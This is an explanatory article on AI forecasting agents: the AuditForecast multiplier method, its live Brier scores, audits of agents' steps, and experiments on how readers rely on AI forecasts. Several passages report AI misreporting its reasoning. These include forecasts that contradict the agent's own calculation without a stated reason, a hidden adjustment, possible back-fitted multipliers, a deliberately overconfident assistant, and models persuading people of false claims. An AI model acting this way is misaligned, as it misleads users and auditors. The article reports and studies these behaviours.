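Suppose the base probability is 20%, or odds of 0.25, and two factors have multipliers of 1.5 and 2. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75, or about 43%. But if the second factor only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same announcement, it adds no evidence and its multiplier should be 1. The correct odds are then 0.375, or about 27%. The arithmetic is right in both cases, so checking it wouldn't reveal that the same evidence was counted twice.

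In one example from Cao and colleagues, the agent forecast whether Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The overnight price was $296.71. If daily price changes average zero with a standard deviation of 1.53%, a rise to $300 has a probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The agent chose three multipliers for these odds: 0.85 because contracts on the main stock indices were falling overnight, 0.78 because Apple had repeatedly passed $300 during the day and slipped back, and 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback. This gave a probability of 18.6%, and Apple did not close above $300.

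Three research agents that wrote ordinary prose gave 75%, 45% and 43% on the same question. The agent that gave 45% wrote that Apple's daily moves have a standard deviation of about 1%, which implies about a 23% chance of the required 0.7% rise. But it put that chance at 30 to 40%, then called the question "essentially a coin toss". One share price on one day isn't enough to tell which method is better, but AuditForecast is meant to prevent gaps like the one between 23% and 45%.

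### Live results

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, each within a week of the forecast. The comparison agent used the same language model and web search but chose its probability at the end of a prose discussion. These are Brier scores, with the market price at the time of the forecast in the last column.

| Model and market | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
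|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |

AuditForecast beat the ordinary agent in every comparison, and GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast also beat the market price on both markets. The GPT-5.4 results come from 562 Polymarket and 220 Kalshi questions, but these amount to fewer independent tests because many were about share prices in the same few weeks, when news of a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rally.

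The gains also depended on the subject. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.1063 to 0.0950 on stocks and from 0.1599 to 0.1257 on cryptocurrencies. On sports it barely changed, from 0.2538 to 0.2517, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. On the 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the multipliers improved the score to 0.0938. Most of the skill on those questions therefore came from standard formulas, and the method may help much less with questions such as whether a union will strike.

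There is little evidence that the multiplication itself improves forecasts. When the agent instead weighed the same kind of factors in prose, its score on 37 events worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0815, a small difference on a very small sample. Murphy's experiment with Bayes' rule did worse than his ordinary system, but it had no calculated base and used many more pieces of evidence, which gave it more chances to count the same information twice.

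Metaculus's evidence also favours base rates over Bayesian updating. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, prize-winning bot makers who rigorously calculated base rates tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38), while prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse in two small experiments.

### Auditing the steps

Because AuditForecast records each step separately, Cao and colleagues could check which models and data the agent chose. They had a language model classify GPT-5.4's base probabilities for share-price questions by the method used. In 91.8% of cases, the agent had done the same as for Apple, assuming that the price follows a standard distribution and calculating the chance of passing the threshold from it.

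The agent was less consistent in how it estimated the size of typical price moves. It sometimes used recent price changes, sometimes the future moves implied by option prices, and sometimes a mixture. All three methods beat the market price on matching questions. The choice made little difference for Apple, since recent changes alone would have given a base of about 23% and option prices about 24%. A reader would probably not have learned of this choice from a prose rationale.

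The multipliers are harder to audit. A multiplier of 0.85 only lowers a 50% chance to 46%, and one outcome can hardly show whether that was right. Another language model researched what had happened after each forecast and judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% had a reasonable size. When a size was wrong, the agent had usually exaggerated it. The judging model knew the outcomes, so hindsight affects its judgments as it does people's.

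The outcomes of many forecasts would be a better test. An auditor could raise all the multipliers to the same power and find the power that gives the best Brier score, as developers already do with the slope in recalibration. If that power were below 1, it would mean that the agent overstates the effect of its factors.

The multipliers also vary between runs. When GPT-5.4 answered the same questions five times, its multipliers for a recurring factor pointed in the same direction in 86% of cases. In the other 14%, the factor counted toward "yes" in one run and "no" in another, or didn't clearly count toward either.

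AuditForecast tells the agent to merge factors that share a cause. On events where this instruction made a difference, the agent kept an average of 1.1 factors with it and 2.6 without it, and its Brier score was 0.088 with it and 0.104 without it. Two stronger language models still found double counting at rates of 6% and 9%, compared with 13% for both without the instruction.

The Apple forecast probably counted the weak market twice. The agent recorded the overnight price of $296.71 about an hour after it noted the falling index contracts, and Apple had closed at $297.84 the evening before. Using the closing price would have given a base of about 32%. So the weak market had probably already lowered the base to 24% before the multiplier of 0.85 lowered the forecast again. Without that multiplier, the forecast would have been 21%. A reader can find this error and work out its effect, which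 is an advantage over a paragraph of prose.

Other steps remain hidden. For a baseball game between Seattle and St. Louis, the agent's report gives a formula that compares the teams' results so far. The formula gives Seattle a 34% chance, but the report states a base of 47%. The agent had moved the results towards 50% because it was early in the season, which is sensible, but the report doesn't say how far. With a base of 34%, the same multipliers would have given Seattle a 43% chance instead of 56%, making St. Louis the favourite.

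Explicit arithmetic can also be arbitrary. Cao and colleagues asked an agent to list its evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights by any method. The agent almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted the weights, as in 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. The sum is easy to check, but nothing justifies starting from 50%. This agent also had worse Brier scores than AuditForecast on 149 live questions.

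AuditForecast rules out a forecast like the one for New York, where the final number contradicted a calculation without a stated reason. To get from 58% to 25%, the agent would have had to write down a multiplier of about 0.24, which a reader could question. But the multiplier would still be the model's own judgement. The model could settle on 25% first and then choose a multiplier that produces it. Finding out whether it did would require experiments on what changes the forecast.

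### Rationales published in advance

Auditors can avoid both selection and hindsight by reading rationales before anyone knows the outcome. They could do this with *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) from Bright Line Watch, a research project on the state of American democracy. The page has forecasts from the commercial systems of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with the companies' rationales, changed only in formatting. It also includes Metaculus forecasts and, for six of the events, political scientists' forecasts. Questions stay on the page after they resolve, so both failures and successes remain visible.

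AI forecasters already disagree with people on some questions. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts of whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator will refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections. AI forecasters consider this more likely than Metaculus forecasters and experts do. (The experts' figures are corrected for their past pessimism.) An auditor could read the rationales now, record which contain errors, and later compare the scores of those forecasts with the scores of the rest. Chai and colleagues found little difference in a similar comparison, but they had only 30 questions.

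The collection has limits for this purpose. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June and FutureSearch between 7 and 27 July, so some differences may come from news in between. The questions all concern one country's politics, and a single event could settle several at once. Some cover 2027 and 2028, so forecasts on those can't be scored for a long time.

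## Experiments on people who read AI forecasts

Most people who receive an AI forecast won't audit it. They will read the number and the explanation and decide how far to rely on them. A useful explanation helps them accept good forecasts and reject bad ones, which is different from raising trust. If an explanation persuades readers to accept 80% of both right and wrong answers, up from 60% of each, they trust the system more but are no better at telling which answers to believe.

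Only a few experiments have tested this on forecasts. Most use questions with known answers, so their results may not fully carry over.

### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's explanations convey its confidence to readers. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which readers don't normally see. They showed people each question and the model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions with four options, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

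| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, small version | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the models. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

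In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever their actual confidence. The models also gave their reasons at length, briefly or not at all. Readers' confidence followed the wording but also rose with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations didn't help readers judge the answers. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

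Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the default explanations. This analysis only simulates a system that matches its wording to its confidence, since nobody in the experiment used one.

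The matched wording didn't help people answer the exam questions, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Readers of forecasts may benefit more, since they can bet less or wait for more news when they learn that a forecast is shaky. But matched wording also passes on the model's errors in confidence, so an overconfident model would still write "I am sure" next to many wrong answers.

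### Forecasting with a good assistant and a biased one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested AI assistance on forecasts of real events. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about the end of that year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Each person could chat with one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The researchers told one to follow the methods of superforecasters and the other to ignore base rates, take extreme positions, admit no uncertainty and present itself as reasonable. The control group used a weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

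The table shows the errors after the researchers limited extreme values and scaled the errors on each question by their spread in the control group. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
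| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, with no significant difference between them. One question accounts for much of this result, which might otherwise suggest that the quality of the advice hardly matters. The question asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network, a huge number that some participants may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher with the overconfident assistant, which happened to bring it closer to the correct answer. Without this question, the reductions were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

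The overconfident assistant helped partly because its users made fewer wild guesses. When the researchers asked it directly how many commercial flights would operate on 31 December, its answer was 46% too high. Its users' average error on that question was still only 0.03, because some control-group guesses were so far off that a 46% error was very small by comparison.

The last column shows that, without the Bitcoin question, the median forecast of this assistant's users was less accurate than the control group's, although their average error was lower. Taking a median partly cancels out wild guesses in opposite directions, but not a bias the forecasters share. An organization that combines its analysts' forecasts could become less accurate if they all used the same biased assistant, even if most of them improved individually.

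The six main questions asked for quantities, not probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that overconfident probabilities are harmless. Every participant had an assistant, so it also doesn't show that either assistant was better than none. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it unlikely that the assistants did harm. The control assistant was weaker and was barred from forecasting, so the gain could come from better reasoning or simply from seeing a number. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that the study does not isolate the mechanism.

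GPT-4 Turbo is now almost three years old, and the assistants in this experiment couldn't search the web. The closest recent test is *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a pilot rather than a replication. Teams of three forecast live Polymarket questions, some with a language model and some without, and each person gave their own forecast.

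| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 35 people without a model | 0.147 |
| 24 people who mostly adopted the model's answer | 0.104 |
| 9 people who used the model to check their own guess | 0.317 |
| 9 people who developed the forecast together with the model | 0.038 |
| Average of the four models alone | 0.055 |
| Market price | 0.035 |

People who had a model averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without one and far worse than the models alone. The nine who used the model to check a guess did worse than someone who always says 50%, which suggests they used it to confirm what they already thought.

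Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards by how they had worked, so the differences don't show that a particular way of using the model improves forecasts. The best group was small, and its score doesn't support the paper's claim that it matched or beat the market. The questions were also easy. A calibrated forecaster would get the market's score of 0.035 on events that were about 96% certain.

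### From a probability to a word and back

A forecast can also change when the system expresses its estimate as a word such as "unlikely" and the reader converts that word back into a rough probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability they attached to each of 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

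The models ranked the words in the same order as people but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. If a model writes "possible" to mean 51%, the average reader will take it to mean about 37%. People are also split on the word, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance. The upward shift may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues consider the evidence for this only suggestive.

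Readers can also infer different probabilities from two phrases that seem equivalent. In the studies of people, the average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. If readers apply these averages, they will put a bill's chance of passing 15 percentage points higher when a report calls it "likely to fail" than when it calls it "unlikely to pass".

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. On average, the answer differed from the original number by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano would have had a smaller average error if it had always answered 50. A provider that uses a small model to summarize a larger model's forecast could therefore distort the forecast before anyone reads it.

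AI forecasters can also misread probability words in the news. If a journalist writes that a strike is "possible" and means 20%, a model may read it as an even chance. Belem and colleagues found that a model reads the same word as a higher probability when the model already believes the statement. A forecaster that expects a strike could therefore treat a cautious article as stronger evidence than it is.

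The new study included no human readers. Its figures for people come from a 1990 summary of words judged mostly outside forecasts, so the losses in practice could be larger or smaller. Stating the forecast as a number avoids most of these losses, but a rationale that calls an event "unlikely" next to a forecast of 45% can still confuse readers.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people follow right and wrong advice in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were right. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns give people's estimated accuracy, calculated from the first two, for an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time.

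| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is 50% right | Accuracy if the AI is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People followed bare wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

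Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. The best display therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right 90% of the time, an explanation improves people's accuracy because they follow the AI more often. That gain shrinks as the AI gets less accurate, and readers can't use an explanation to tell which answers are wrong.

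Some explanations contradicted themselves, which accidentally gave readers a sign that the answer might be wrong. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. A more polished explanation could therefore leave readers worse off by removing the only sign of an error.

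Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of this difference may be because careful people click more.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used tasks somewhat closer to forecasting. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount, with GPT-4o's prediction to help them. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't make their predictions more accurate. Making the explanations more persuasive didn't improve accuracy either, and may have made it harder for people to tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

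In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, while adding an explanation raised only their confidence. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that a model's arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it, even on common-sense questions they could judge for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment, partly on forecasting questions, in which language models were better than people at persuading others of both true and false statements.

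### Confidence displays and track records

Showing people the AI's confidence has had mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an income prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people trusted the AI more when it showed high confidence, as they should, but the researchers found no evidence that the display made people's predictions more accurate. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which showing a model's uncertainty did improve decisions. The benefit probably depends on whether the confidence is well calibrated and whether people know enough to do better than the AI when its confidence is low.

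Explaining why an AI is uncertain may have little effect. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), such explanations changed neither people's trust nor their confidence in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that people were only about 0.2 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high.

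A track record can help people reject a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. After four conversations, the researchers measured how often the AI persuaded people on a fifth question. When people had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were at least as willing to believe an AI that had been wrong every time.

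People get this feedback on forecasts late, sometimes after years, and in a form that is hard to interpret. An AI that is always wrong is much easier to catch than one whose 80% forecasts come true 65% of the time. Even someone who remembered every outcome would need about 70 forecasts at 80% to reliably detect the difference between 80% and 65%. Users can't be expected to keep such a record, so the provider or an independent body has to keep one for them.

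### What a forecast report should show

A useful report would start with a number, since words can shift a forecast by ten points or more. Without a number, readers also have to guess how strong a recommendation is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received AI recommendations without numbers almost never moved away from them, but they changed their beliefs less when they had started near 50%.

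A forecast's rationale should be short, because extra length makes readers more confident without helping them judge the forecast. Each important claim should link to its source. Few people follow links, so quoting the source's decisive sentence next to the claim might help more, though these experiments didn't test that.

A report should show when repeated runs gave widely different probabilities or when rewording the question changed the answer. It should also show how often similar forecasts came true. For example, a report on a possible strike might read: "We forecast a 30% chance of a strike. Ten runs ranged from 12% to 48%. Of 80 earlier labour disputes that we forecast at 25 to 35%, 22 ended in a strike." A report that calculates the forecast from separate factors would also let readers change a factor they disagree with.

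These recommendations combine results from different tasks, mostly with older models, and a rationale could meet all of them without being faithful. Researchers could test them on forecasts by repeating the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues with current systems and yes-or-no questions, giving some people the new report and others an ordinary rationale. They should also include a group with no AI. The new report works if it leads people to follow the good assistant more and the overconfident one less. If they follow both more, the report is only more persuasive.
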